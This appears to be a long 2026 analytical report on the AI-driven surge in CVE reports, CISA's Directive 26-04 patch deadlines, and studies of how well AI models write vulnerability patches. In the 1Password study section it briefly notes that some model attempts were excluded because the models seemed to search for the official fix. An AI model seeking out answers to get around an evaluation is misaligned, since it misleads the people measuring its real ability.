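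Working demonstrations seem to be the most dangerous thing to publish. Cornelißen also reports that the security company CrowdStrike found that, where a demonstration was public, 88 per cent of attacks began within 48 hours of its release. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (ROI AI, 2026), a May contribution to a mailing-list debate, takes a similar position. It accepts that developers may work on a fix in public but calls it careless to publish the reports themselves.

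Since 26 October, curl has sent reports of low and medium severity straight to its public issue tracker and kept only high and critical ones private. More than 90 per cent of recent submissions fell below high severity, and Stenberg hopes that more people will help to assess and fix these now that they are public. The danger is that somebody will publish a serious flaw, thinking it is minor. Researchers usually rate their finds higher than the curl team does, however, so they should more often make the opposite mistake and report a minor flaw privately.

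On this evidence, the Arizona State team is right that disclosure is becoming riskier, but that risk is a better reason to limit what people publish than to keep users uninformed.

### Whether the program can keep up

Cerkovnik told the Black Hat audience that the CVE Program "will find a way to scale". Katie Noble, who leads product security incident response at Intel and sits on the program's board, said at DEF CON that the program had not been designed for so many reports and could no longer keep up.

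Eric Geller of Cybersecurity Dive heard both views repeatedly at Black Hat. Optimists pointed out that the CVE Program had coped when fuzzing produced a jump in reports. Others thought AI was a different problem because so many reports would describe flaws badly or describe ones that didn't exist. Fuzzing is a weaker precedent than it looks because maintainers can reproduce the crashes a fuzzer finds, whereas a language model can also produce a persuasive report of a crash that never happens.

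Cerkovnik and Noble may have had different parts of the work in mind. Cerkovnik's confidence has held up for issuing numbers, which is easy to share out. The program grew from 502 CNAs at the end of March to more than 530 by August, and it went on to record twice as many flaws as in 2025. Noble's worry better fits the evidence on checking reports, which is harder to share out because it takes someone who knows the software. The forum notes describe backlogs, delayed CVEs and widespread burnout. Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, told another Black Hat panel that unfixed flaws were piling up higher than ever. *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws* (Miller, 2026) also quotes a British official who blamed years of underinvestment.

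People also disagreed about what to call the flood of reports. At the July forum, Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security gave a talk titled "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled". Gamblin argued that the program exists to give flaws names, that a longer list partly shows that more organisations are looking for flaws and recording what they find, and that words like "apocalypse" frighten managers into poor decisions. At Black Hat, Cerkovnik recalled a forum speaker who wanted to "kill the word", and sympathised. She thought a serious threat is harder to act on when its name is a joke and makes it sound unsolvable. She also recalled that people who run product security teams had told the same forum they were "inundated".

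Gamblin's argument is about what the count means, so a high count can't refute it. But the count has outpaced Gamblin's April forecast of 70,135 CVEs for all of 2026.

### AI companies as numbering authorities, and other remedies

Cerkovnik had said in April that AI companies should have a bigger part in the program. By August the program had given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary CNA status, which lets them issue numbers for flaws that their models find in certain software by other makers. (OpenAI has a separate policy for flaws in its own technology.)

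The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out the conditions. A person has to validate each finding, and the company has to supply evidence that others can reproduce. The company may not issue a number for a product whose maker is already a CNA. Other makers can choose a CNA, but if no CNA has issued a number within 72 hours of the company's message, the company can issue one and publish the record. The company should check for duplicates, propose a fix where it can, and leave out flaws that would matter only in unrealistic set-ups. The pilot runs for six months and ends with a formal review.

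Seventy-two hours is very short for a volunteer with weeks of reports waiting. The rules require the company to notify makers before it goes public and to avoid creating zero-days where it can, so it should presumably hold back the record of a serious flaw until a fix exists. However, the rules don't set a minimum time for holding it back.

The pilot may improve the quality of records, but it can't save the program much work. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs by 9 November, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total. The Linux kernel project happened to publish the same number in three days in July, according to Risky Bulletin's *Linux kernel discloses 442 CVEs as AI bugpocalypse settles in*.

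Automated triage could make a larger difference. A filter that correctly removed a quarter of the reports in the invented queue would stop the backlog from growing. CISA is studying which parts of its own triage to automate. At the University of California, Irvine, Jessy Ayala's team is developing a system called MINT, which checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist, judges the report's quality and severity in the context of the project, and writes a summary for a maintainer. A check like that should catch the slop of early 2026, but convincing reports are harder to catch. Erick Galinkin of the chipmaker NVIDIA told the forum that models misclassify findings, sometimes fail without warning, and can be manipulated. Galinkin suggested that they rate severity better when they judge each component of the CVSS score separately than when they produce a number directly. Researchers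 at the forum generally liked what automation had done for them so far, while open-source maintainers tended to say it had saved them little manual work.

The forum didn't settle on any major change to the program. Its organisers had presented it as a chance to listen, and the main follow-up actions were a larger survey and a search for possible working-group projects. The White House's Gold Eagle clearing house is a separate effort.

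The European Union has its own vulnerability database, the EUVD, and some experts have worried that a flaw could end up with unconnected entries in different parts of the world. Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, said at Black Hat that this wasn't happening, because the EUVD is built around CVE numbers. Europeans have had reason to want some independence, since CISA's contract with MITRE nearly expired in April 2025 and experts began to ask whether the US government should be in charge of the catalogue at all. Cerkovnik now says the program is financially sound. Her claim in April 2026 that funding had "never been an issue" is hard to reconcile with the contract nearly expiring a year earlier. Lisa Olson of Microsoft said at DEF CON that most regulators still wanted CVE to remain the standard, but that a competitor could replace it if the program didn't meet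 current demands.

### Past 100,000

By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Both counts were more than double the 2025 total, with more than six weeks of the year left.

In February the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) said 70,000 to 100,000 CVEs were "entirely possible" in 2026 and put the top of its 90 per cent range near 118,000, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). In June FIRST revised its forecast to about 66,000, and the actual total probably passed that number in September.

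The pace was still rising in the autumn. Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, listed 57,883 CVEs for the first eight months. Reaching CVE.ICU's mid-November figure from that total would require about 16,000 more CVEs a month. Trackers' counts differ slightly, but much too little to explain that increase.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes a majority of the growth to AI discovery. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that CNAs, the organisations that can issue CVEs, have been clearing old backlogs, that GitHub publishes more advisories and that there is more software. Zero Day Clock cites the growing number of CNAs, but this cause must be fairly small for 2026, because their number rose by only about 6 per cent between March and August. Nobody seems to have measured how much each of the other causes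 contributed.

The Linux kernel's CVE team complicates matters further by assigning a number to almost any fix that might matter, because developers often can't tell whether a bug they fix was exploitable. A FreeBSD forum thread, *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release*, quotes this policy to explain the project's high totals. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) describes a chart by Kroah-Hartman in which kernel releases had around 500 CVEs each for several years, then around 1,000 from version 7.0 and more than 1,500 in version 7.2. Most were low-priority or affected obsolete drivers and features. The policy spares kernel developers the arguments over severity that take up so much of the curl team's time, but everyone who runs Linux has to work out which CVEs matter to them.

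The Linux kernel's maintainers still have to read the reports, which rose from two or three a week two years earlier to between five and ten a day in 2026, roughly a twentyfold increase. In May Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". The maintainers have responded partly by deleting code. Earlier in the year they removed a batch of old drivers and all the code for ISDN, a digital telephone standard from the 1980s, which together had dozens of CVEs. Anyone who still needs that code has to stay on an older kernel or maintain it themselves.

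## How CISA wants organisations to choose which flaws to fix

CISA officials argued at Black Hat that organisations facing this many CVEs should stop trying to fix everything. On Tuesday's panel, the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, said it was impossible to secure everything at once and called for "ruthless prioritization", with public health and safety, national security and the economy coming first (full remarks in IANS's *Black Hat*, 2026). On Thursday, Lindsey Cerkovnik went further, telling security leaders to think about how to convince their bosses that "not patching something, ever, is an option", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

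The main reason to prioritise flaws is that time is limited. Fixing a flaw that nobody will ever attack takes hours away from fixing one that somebody will. The main difficulty is predicting which flaws attackers will use.

### What a CVSS score measures

Most organisations already prioritise flaws, usually by fixing those with a high or critical CVSS score. They use the base score, which describes the flaw itself and is the same for everybody. Under version 3.1 of the standard, the person scoring a flaw answers eight questions. Four are about how hard the attack is: whether it works over a network, whether it needs unusual conditions, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a victim has to do something such as click a link. Three are about damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system. The last is whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component.

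Each answer stands for a number. When the damage doesn't spread, the calculation goes like this:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack route × complexity × account needed × victim's help
- Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability))

The base score is the sum of the exploitability and impact scores, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. If anyone can attack over a network, with no account and no help from a victim, exploitability is 3.89. Complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability gives an impact of 5.87. Together they give a base score of 9.8, which is critical because it is at least 9.0.

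That calculation doesn't depend on whether anyone is attacking the flaw, as CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a directive from 2021, pointed out. It also doesn't depend on whether an attacker can reach a particular copy of the software. A flaw that works "over a network" gets the same score on a server facing the internet as on one connected only to two computers in the same room. Flaws that do different kinds of damage can also get the same score. One that leaks all of a server's data and one that only lets an attacker crash it can both score 7.5.

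FIRST, which maintains CVSS, offers additional threat and environmental metrics that bring the score closer to real risk. Calpouzos says hardly anyone uses them because the information they need is hard to get. The threat metrics cover whether a working exploit exists, which can change overnight and which most organisations have no good way to find out. The environmental metrics depend on each organisation's own systems, so nobody can look them up. In practice, people treat the base score as a measure of risk, even though those who assign scores often find that technically correct answers produce a far higher number than they would have chosen.

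Calpouzos heard Andersen suggest at the conference that scoring flaws might be a lost cause, and that defenders could instead use a set of attributes and act on the most important ones. CISA had introduced a very similar approach for federal agencies two months earlier.

### Directive 26-04

CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June 2026, replacing directives from 2019 and 2021. According to CISA's announcement (2026), agencies must fix high-risk flaws rapidly and may defer action on low-risk ones. Under the earlier directives, agencies had 15 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems and roughly two weeks to fix any flaw that attackers were known to be using, according to Automox, which sells patching software. Carpenter (2026), in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04*, notes that the new deadlines do not depend on CVSS scores.

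Four variables decide how long an agency has. The directive's text, which the threat intelligence company Red Sky Alliance reposted, defines them roughly as follows:

- Exposure: whether outsiders can reach the machine over a public network such as the internet.
- Known exploitation: whether the flaw is in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have actually used.
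- Automation: whether an attacker can automate every step, from finding targets to exploiting them.
- Technical impact: whether the attacker gains total or only partial control of the software. A flaw that reliably reveals login credentials counts as total, and one that lets an attacker crash the software counts as partial.

Exposure depends on the machine, while the other three depend on the flaw, so one flaw can have different deadlines on two machines in the same office. Four yes-or-no answers make 16 combinations, which CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* sets out one by one. They fit into a smaller table:

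| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and triage |
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and triage | 3 days | 3 days and triage |

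"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the machine. Cerkovnik's "ever" is therefore not quite right, although an agency that retires the machine first will never patch the flaw.

"Triage" means forensic triage, a check for signs that an attacker has already got in. A patch fixes the flaw but doesn't remove an attacker who has already exploited it. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, summarises CISA's recommended timetable. Within two hours of a flaw entering the catalogue, an agency should know whether triage is needed. It should then save any data in memory that would be lost when a machine shuts down, before installing the patch. Analysis follows on the second day and a written report on the third.

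Chris Butera, acting head of CISA's cybersecurity division, summarised the table for reporters by saying that a flaw with three or more of the four attributes needs fixing within three days (AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*). Automox objects that the combination of attributes matters, not the count. Butera's rule picks out exactly the five combinations that have a three-day deadline, but for flaws with fewer attributes, the count isn't enough to determine the deadline. A flaw whose only attribute is known exploitation has a 14-day deadline, while one whose only attribute is total control can wait for an upgrade.

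The deadlines are in calendar days, so a flaw listed on a Friday with a three-day deadline is due on Monday. An agency usually gets more time if it takes the affected machine off the internet, and less if the flaw is added to the KEV catalogue. Automox's example of gaining time is a known exploited, automatable flaw that gives total control, but the table allows three days for that flaw whether or not the machine is online.

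The time limit starts when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency finds it on a machine and records it, whichever comes first. Read literally, this means an agency that found a flaw weeks before the listing and was relying on a 60-day deadline could be late on the day CISA lists it.

The directive binds civilian agencies of the federal executive branch. It exempts national security systems and some systems run by the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. It applies to contractors only through their contracts, which agencies must now review, and to cloud companies through FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for government use. FedRAMP (2026) made its corresponding rules compulsory from 7 December 2026, and after 7 March 2027 it will revoke the certification of any service that doesn't follow them.

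Other organisations don't have to comply, but CISA encourages them to. Automox expects auditors and insurers to spread the new deadlines anyway, as they did with the KEV catalogue, which private companies never had to follow either.

### Two invented flaws

Suppose an agency tracks its office supplies with a program on an internal server. A flaw in the program lets anyone with an ordinary employee login take over the server. Because the attacker needs an account, the exploitability score falls to 2.84, but the impact score is still 5.87, and the base score is 8.8. A team that sorts flaws by CVSS score would put this one near the top of its list.

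The directive lets the agency leave the flaw until the next upgrade, because total control is the only one of its attributes that applies. Outsiders can't reach the server, no one is known to have used the flaw, and an attacker can't automate the whole attack because they would first need to obtain a login at each target.

The same agency has a public website where people book appointments. A flaw there lets anyone see only the names of people with bookings that day. The flaw has the maximum exploitability score of 3.89 but an impact score of only 1.41, which gives it a base score of 5.3, or medium. Because the site is on the internet and a simple script could find others like it and copy the names, the agency has 14 days to fix the flaw after recording it. Once attackers start using the flaw and CISA adds it to the catalogue, the agency has three days.

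One objection to this result is that losing a server is worse than losing a list of names, and an attacker who steals an employee's password could still use the supplies flaw. An agency that leaves it open is relying on its other defences to keep such attackers out. Carpenter thinks they probably will, because although attackers already inside a network sometimes exploit further flaws, the vast majority of exploitation happens on public-facing systems. If attackers began using the supplies flaw and CISA listed it, the deadline would shorten to 14 days.

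### Whether agencies can meet the deadlines

Before issuing the directive, CISA tried the scheme on the flaws at one large agency. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that only 1 per cent needed fixing within three days, and 60 per cent could wait for an upgrade. AFCEA reports the same percentages as if they covered federal agencies in general. Butera expects the time saved on the 60 per cent to make up for the faster work on the 1 per cent, and hopes agencies will have no extra work overall.

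Tod Beardsley, the former CISA official on the CVE board, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Both could be right about the numbers, because on a network with 200,000 unfixed flaws across all its machines, 1 per cent would still be 2,000.

Recent patching figures support Beardsley's view. CISA's blog post on the directive, quoted by CyberScoop, cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws in the KEV catalogue in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time to a full fix was 43 days. Those figures cover more than federal agencies, which have been required to fix KEV flaws since 2021 and may well do better. But Cybersecurity Dive points out that even some cabinet departments have small security teams and don't know everything that is on their networks. Software makers also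 sometimes need more than three days to produce a patch, in which case an agency may have to disconnect a system it depends on. Butera said CISA had set the deadline at three days rather than 24 hours because agencies could meet it.

Missing data may be as big a problem as a shortage of staff. The directive says that CISA publishes the answers on automation and impact for every CVE through the Vulnrichment project, but Garrity found in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that only 45.8 per cent of CVEs had them. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells a fuller set of the same data, and the gap may be smaller for new flaws than for old ones. For an unlisted flaw on an internet-facing machine, the answers determine whether the deadline is three days or 60. Carpenter adds that in June few if any commercial scanners could sort flaws by these attributes.

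The deadlines apply only from 7 December 2026, so results from the agencies themselves will have to wait until 2027.

### Whether most flaws can wait

The best evidence for Cerkovnik's position is the low share of flaws that attackers exploit. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts it at about 1.4 per cent for the first half of 2026, based on 495 flaws with a first sign of exploitation, down from 1.9 per cent a year earlier. The share fell because more CVEs were published. If about half of 2025's CVEs appeared in its first six months, 1.9 per cent of them would be roughly 460 flaws, so the number exploited rose by less than a tenth while the number of new CVEs rose by almost half. An earlier VulnCheck count, reported in CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*, found that attackers had used 422 of the more than 40,000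 flaws published in 2025.

Flaws found with AI don't look more dangerous than others so far. VulnCheck (2026) could attribute 1,061 CVEs to AI-assisted discovery, and attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent. Many of these flaws are probably recent, so attackers have had less time to use them. Such counts also miss attacks that nobody noticed.

A low share of exploited flaws helps defenders only if they can tell in advance which flaws will be exploited. The KEV catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already exploited, and AI is making that record a weaker guide to which ones they will exploit next. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), Hido Cohen of the security company Dream described an attacker who had a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed and used it against government customers. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, argued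 in July that waiting for confirmed exploitation was becoming riskier for widely used products on the internet, and that the catalogue would have to change. Garrity says the catalogue already lags, sometimes listing a flaw months or years after the first evidence of attacks.

The nine-hour figure comes from one company's anecdote and is far below the 80-day median for exploited flaws in early 2026. CIO Dive reports that AI-generated demonstrations accounted for much of the 16.5 per cent rise in published exploits in 2025, and that a lot of that code didn't work. Models have improved since, so this is less reassuring now.

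The directive partly allows for Easterly's objection, because an unlisted flaw still has a three-day deadline if it is exposed, can be exploited automatically and gives an attacker total control. The directive is weaker in how it treats automation. An attack is often hard to automate because a person has to adapt it to each target, but AI agents are good at adapting things. FedRAMP therefore tells cloud companies to assume that attackers can automate any exploit unless there is evidence that they can't.

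If agencies made the same assumption, only the two right-hand columns of the table would apply, and neither contains "next upgrade". The 60 per cent of flaws that could wait indefinitely at the agency CISA studied would be due within 60 days. The deadline for unlisted flaws that give total control of an internet-facing machine would drop from 14 days to three if they had previously counted as hard to automate. Cerkovnik's advice therefore holds up well for flaws on machines that outsiders can't reach, as long as attacks on them still take human effort. For machines on the internet, the 2026 evidence supports giving most flaws lower priority, but offers little support for waiting for proof of an attack before fixing them.

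Eric Geller's point that attackers prefer the simplest way in, often a default password, also applies to choosing which flaws to fix. In a discussion that Cybersecurity Dive published after the conference, he said this was true even of attacks on very large companies, except defence contractors. He cited recently hacked water utilities, which had left insecure equipment on the internet despite years of warnings.

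Verizon's figures, as Tenable (2026) summarises them, support Geller's claim that most break-ins don't need a software flaw, since exploited vulnerabilities began only 31 per cent of breaches. Geller's claim that default passwords are the likelier route is weaker, because exploited vulnerabilities were still the most common way into an organisation and default passwords would be only part of the other 69 per cent.

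An unchanged password usually has no CVE number, so an agency could meet every deadline in the directive and still have one on its network. According to TechFinitive's *CISA issues guidance on how organisations can handle the "Patch Apocalypse"*, CISA urged organisations in August to check what they have on the internet, remove whatever doesn't need to be there, and protect the rest with strong passwords and a second login step. It also published the results of two simulated attacks. One organisation's security team caught the intruders early and contained them. The other organisation also had security controls, but its poorly tuned alerts gave the intruders much more room to move around.

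## Whether AI-written patches work

CISA's deadlines only help if the software's maker has a working patch. Maintainers with a months-long backlog of reports have good reason to let AI write patches as well as look for flaws. On 6 August, the password-manager company 1Password released research at Black Hat suggesting that they should check those patches carefully.

### The 1Password study

In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Keith Hoodlet, who leads 1Password's research group, Off-by-1 Labs, had two AI models write thousands of patches for six recent flaws. The models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, ran in their makers' coding agents. The flaws were in the Linux kernel, Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, the programming toolkit Spring AI and Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. These projects are written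 mainly in C, C++, Java and TypeScript.

The researchers wanted hard cases that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. They chose serious flaws that were disclosed between 26 March and 12 May 2026 and whose official fix changed several files, functions or code paths.

The researchers wrote nine prompts for each of six flaws, some with correct guidance about the cause or the fix and some with wrong guidance. The models either wrote the patch in one go, revised it with the help of a validator, or explored freely. For each flaw, two models each made 20 attempts at all 27 combinations of prompt and method, producing 6,480 patches in total. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked for the official fix.

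Each remaining patch was graded by the model that wrote it, which had no memory of doing so, and by the other model. Both used the official fix as the standard, and the published results average their grades.

Forrester gave the results as 26 per cent of patches fully fixing the flaw, 20 per cent fixing it but changing how the software behaved, and more than half leaving a path open, adding a flaw, or both. Underhill (2026), in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, and flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique, give enough detail to divide up the last group. Out of 1,000 patches, the results would be roughly:

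| Result | Patches |
|---|---|
| Closes the flaw and changes nothing else | 260 |
| Closes the flaw but changes how the software behaves | 201 |
| Leaves the flaw open in at least one place | 493 |
| Adds a new flaw, whether or not it closes the old one | 45 |

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) classes more than a third of the 260 patches that closed the flaw as fragile, because they blocked the way to the dangerous code but left it in place. On its website, 1Password says 17 per cent of all 1,000 patches, or 170, were robust. Hoodlet told Underhill that the figure was 17 per cent of the 260, which would be only 44. But removing a third of the 260 leaves about 170, so the website is probably right.

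An attempt cost $2.11 with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude, so a clean patch costs roughly $10, not counting the larger expense of checking which patches are clean.

### How a bad patch passes its test

In the invented calendar, anyone with an account can read anyone else's appointments. The researcher who reports the flaw demonstrates it by opening a colleague's dentist appointment on the appointment page. An AI agent adds a permission check to that page and reruns the demonstration, which no longer opens the appointment, so the patch passes its test. But the calendar's printable weekly view fetches appointments through the same function and has no check, so it still shows the dentist appointment.

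A better patch puts the check in the shared function, so it covers every page. But an agent could make the check too strict and let only the owner see an appointment, which would stop the leak but also prevent people invited to the meeting from seeing it.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from real software. It concerns a flaw in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. When a program passes many values to a function, mruby's compiler should pack them into a list. In one case it miscounted and didn't pack them, so the part of mruby that runs programs treated an ordinary value as a list and crashed. The developers corrected the count. An AI agent instead added a check where the crash happened. This stopped the reported crash, but other routines that read values the same way had no check. Also, if the value happened to be a list, mruby continued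 with the wrong data and gave no error.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, give an example of a patch that is too strict. PHP's `range()` function, which lists the values between two limits, crashed on the odd call `range(9.9, [])`. One plausible patch stops the crash by rejecting mixed types of input. It passes all of PHP's existing tests, but it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is meant to accept. PHP's developers added a test for that call when they fixed the flaw.

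Better checking therefore has to cover other ways to trigger the flaw and ordinary use of the software. Shen and colleagues automated both. For each flaw, they ran two fuzzers for ten minutes each, one that stayed close to the known crash and one that explored more widely. The first typically found 33 new inputs that caused the crash, and the second found four. A patch had to prevent the crash on all of these inputs. The patched software also had to give the same output on harmless inputs as a version with a hand-checked reference patch, and pass the project's own tests.

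Maintainers can do only part of this. They can generate more crashing inputs for a newly found flaw, but they have no reference patch to compare with, so somebody still has to know what the software is supposed to do. The project's own tests may not help either. *cve bench*, a small benchmark of 20 real flaws, was meant to judge patches by the maintainers' tests, but many official fixes came without any.

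### Why other studies report better results

Researchers at Georgia Tech got much better results early in 2026. In Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), ten combinations of agent and model each tried to fix 63 flaws written for the final of the AI Cyber Challenge. The best combination fixed about 45 (71 per cent), while an agent with a 2025 model had fixed 33 (52 per cent). The team reviewed the patches by hand, so lenient automatic grading can't explain the high score.

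More capable models can't explain it either, since Team Atlanta used older models than 1Password did. Shen and colleagues also tested one of the models 1Password used, Claude Opus 4.8. Running in Claude Code, it solved 56.8 per cent of their 213 flaws in C and C++ software, more than twice the 26 per cent that 1Password reported for its two models together. The best agent, Codex with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 59.2 per cent. Sixty-seven of the flaws went unsolved by all 11 agents.

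Much of the gap probably comes from three differences in design. The first is the guidance given to the models. According to Underhill, the models in the 1Password study fixed the flaw 65.0 per cent of the time with accurate guidance, 50.4 per cent with none and 15.2 per cent with wrong guidance. These figures appear to include patches that also changed the software's behaviour. The models often followed wrong instructions even when their own results contradicted them. The wrong-guidance result is useful because a developer can easily give a wrong hint, but including it lowers an average that readers may take for the models' normal performance.

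Testing also differed. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026) reports that Trail of Bits, a security company, reviewed the study in September and found that some prompts had forbidden the agents to test. Team Atlanta gave its agents up to three attempts and showed them the error after each failure.

The choice of flaws may matter most. Even when 1Password gave the models only correct information, just 31 per cent of the patches were clean. All six of its flaws needed changes in several places, whereas Team Atlanta aimed for variety and didn't pick flaws for being hard to patch. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause was far from the crash, but the fix could still be small. Wheeler, writing for the Open Source Security Foundation, points out that many real flaws need changes to only one line or a few neighbouring lines, and that AI can be especially good at those.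 1Password's 6,080 graded patches also cover only six flaws, and success varied considerably between them, so the average is a poor guide to how well AI would patch other flaws.

Favourable results can overstate a model's ability, because the model may reproduce the official fix to an old flaw from its training data. When Shen and colleagues ran agents on an existing benchmark of public flaws, about a quarter of the patches closely matched what the developers had written. For their own benchmark, they moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and rewrote the surrounding code, so their 59.2 per cent is less likely to reflect memorisation.

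All four studies found a large difference between stopping the known attack or crash and actually fixing the flaw:

| Study | What it tested | Stops the known attack or crash | Correct under fuller checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mierczuk and colleagues | Two models, 6 complex flaws | 86% | 26% |
| Shen and colleagues | Best agent, 213 flaws | 97% | 59% |
| Le and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, 112 flaws | 90% | 61% |
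| Team Atlanta | Best agents, 63 flaws | about 90% | 71% |

The 86 per cent comes from the Trail of Bits review, which covered 3,067 of the patches. Team Atlanta's 90 per cent is an estimate from its other figures. Le and colleagues counted a patch as correct if it passed the tests that developers had added with their own fix, but some reasonable alternatives may fail those tests.

If 86 per cent of the 1,000 patches in the earlier example stopped the demonstration, a team that used that as its only test would accept 860 patches. At most 260 of those would be clean, so the team would accept at least 600 bad ones.

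Newer models are slowly narrowing this difference. Le and colleagues found that, of the patches that stopped the crash, 44 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.0's failed the developers' tests, compared with 33 per cent of Opus 4.7's.

### How far to trust the 26 per cent

The 1Password study has a serious weakness in its grading. According to flyingpenguin, the paper reports that the automatic grades matched the researchers' own judgement only 65.9 per cent of the time. The graders also took the official fix for the kernel flaw as correct, but it contained a small error that the kernel's developers fixed in their next change. The models repeated that error in 248 patches, and the graders caught it in 24. Counting the 224 they missed would raise the share of patches that add a flaw from 4.5 per cent to roughly 8 per cent. The graders also passed many Chrome patches that only moved the flaw elsewhere.

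flyingpenguin presents these mistakes as grounds for dismissing the study, but they made the patches look better than they were. The wrong guidance and the limits on testing made the models look worse than they could be. Nobody has worked out which effect was larger. In October, 1Password revised its account of the study and acknowledged that its constraints may have limited what the models produced.

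The study also had no human comparison. The kernel developers' own first fix was faulty, so people may have scored well below 100 per cent.

Some of the critics had a stake in the argument. Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a project to fix open-source software with AI, and the 1Password paper criticised two of its patches. Hussain (2026), a former Trail of Bits employee, writes in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that everyone who wrote the paper had also worked there before joining 1Password. Hussain's main complaint, which is easy to check, is that the paper claimed there was very little earlier work but didn't cite AutoPatchBench, a benchmark that Meta (2025) had released with extra fuzzing and a comparison of program behaviour.

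Patch the Planet is a more hopeful example of AI patching because people took part throughout. In its first week, dozens of engineers worked with maintainers and AI models and submitted 64 proposed code changes to open-source projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many of the changes were accepted by maintainers or how many worked.

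Mierczuk and colleagues argue that reviewing a complex patch properly takes at least as much understanding as writing one. If so, AI saves little time on the hardest flaws, however cheap the attempts are. It should save more on small fixes that a maintainer can check quickly. Some of the checking can also be automated. Team Atlanta had a model choose between patches from several agents, and its choices were generally at least as good as the best single agent's patches. Three candidates were usually enough. In CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*, Tim Jarrett of the security company Veracode suggests reviewing each patch with a different tool from the one that wrote it, so that people can concentrate on the doubtful cases.

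### From the maker to the user

Most of the flaws that AI has found remain unpatched. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws its models had found and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to a November article in Infosecurity Magazine. By that count, about 4 per cent were fixed, though the ledger seems to lag behind Anthropic's own dashboard. Maintainers may not have read many of the reports yet, so the low share isn't evidence that AI writes bad patches.

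Large companies can patch faster. Microsoft's July release had 622 fixes, and Krebs on Security, reporter Brian Krebs's site, counted at least 398 in August. In October, it reported more than 1,400, more than Microsoft had released in any earlier full year. Microsoft credited language models for the volume.

Windows fixes come in bundles, so an administrator has far fewer than 1,400 updates to install, but one fix that breaks something can hold up all the others in its bundle. If each fix has a 1 in 2,000 chance of breaking something a company depends on, the chance of at least one problem is about 6 per cent with 118 fixes, Microsoft's total for May, and about 50 per cent with 1,400.

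Waiting to install fixes also becomes riskier. Attackers eventually use 1.4 per cent of published flaws. At that rate, they would use about 20 of the 1,400, and nobody can be sure in advance which ones. No company runs every Microsoft product, so both risks are smaller for any one company, but they still grow with the number of fixes. WeLiveSecurity warns that this growth could overwhelm security teams that already struggled to patch in time.

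The usual compromise is to install an update on a few machines, watch for problems, and then extend it to the rest, keeping a way to go back. For most machines, a week of testing adds little risk, because attackers usually take much longer than that to start using a published flaw. The same delay is riskier for servers on the internet, because some attackers have a working exploit within hours. If one of those servers has a serious flaw, a short outage caused by a bad patch is usually easier to recover from than a break-in.

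However, testing by users catches only some bad patches. A company that tests the repaired calendar will soon notice if guests can't see their meetings. It probably won't notice that the weekly view still shows everyone's appointments, because it is only checking that the calendar works. Many scanners rely on the version number, so they would list the flaw as fixed.

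## David Weston's case for prevention over faster patching

David Weston, Microsoft's corporate vice president for AI security, argued in Wednesday's keynote that defenders who rely on patching will lose. Even a company that tests every patch and installs it on time fixes flaws one by one, after somebody has found them. Weston wanted defenders to focus instead on building software in which whole classes of flaw can't occur.

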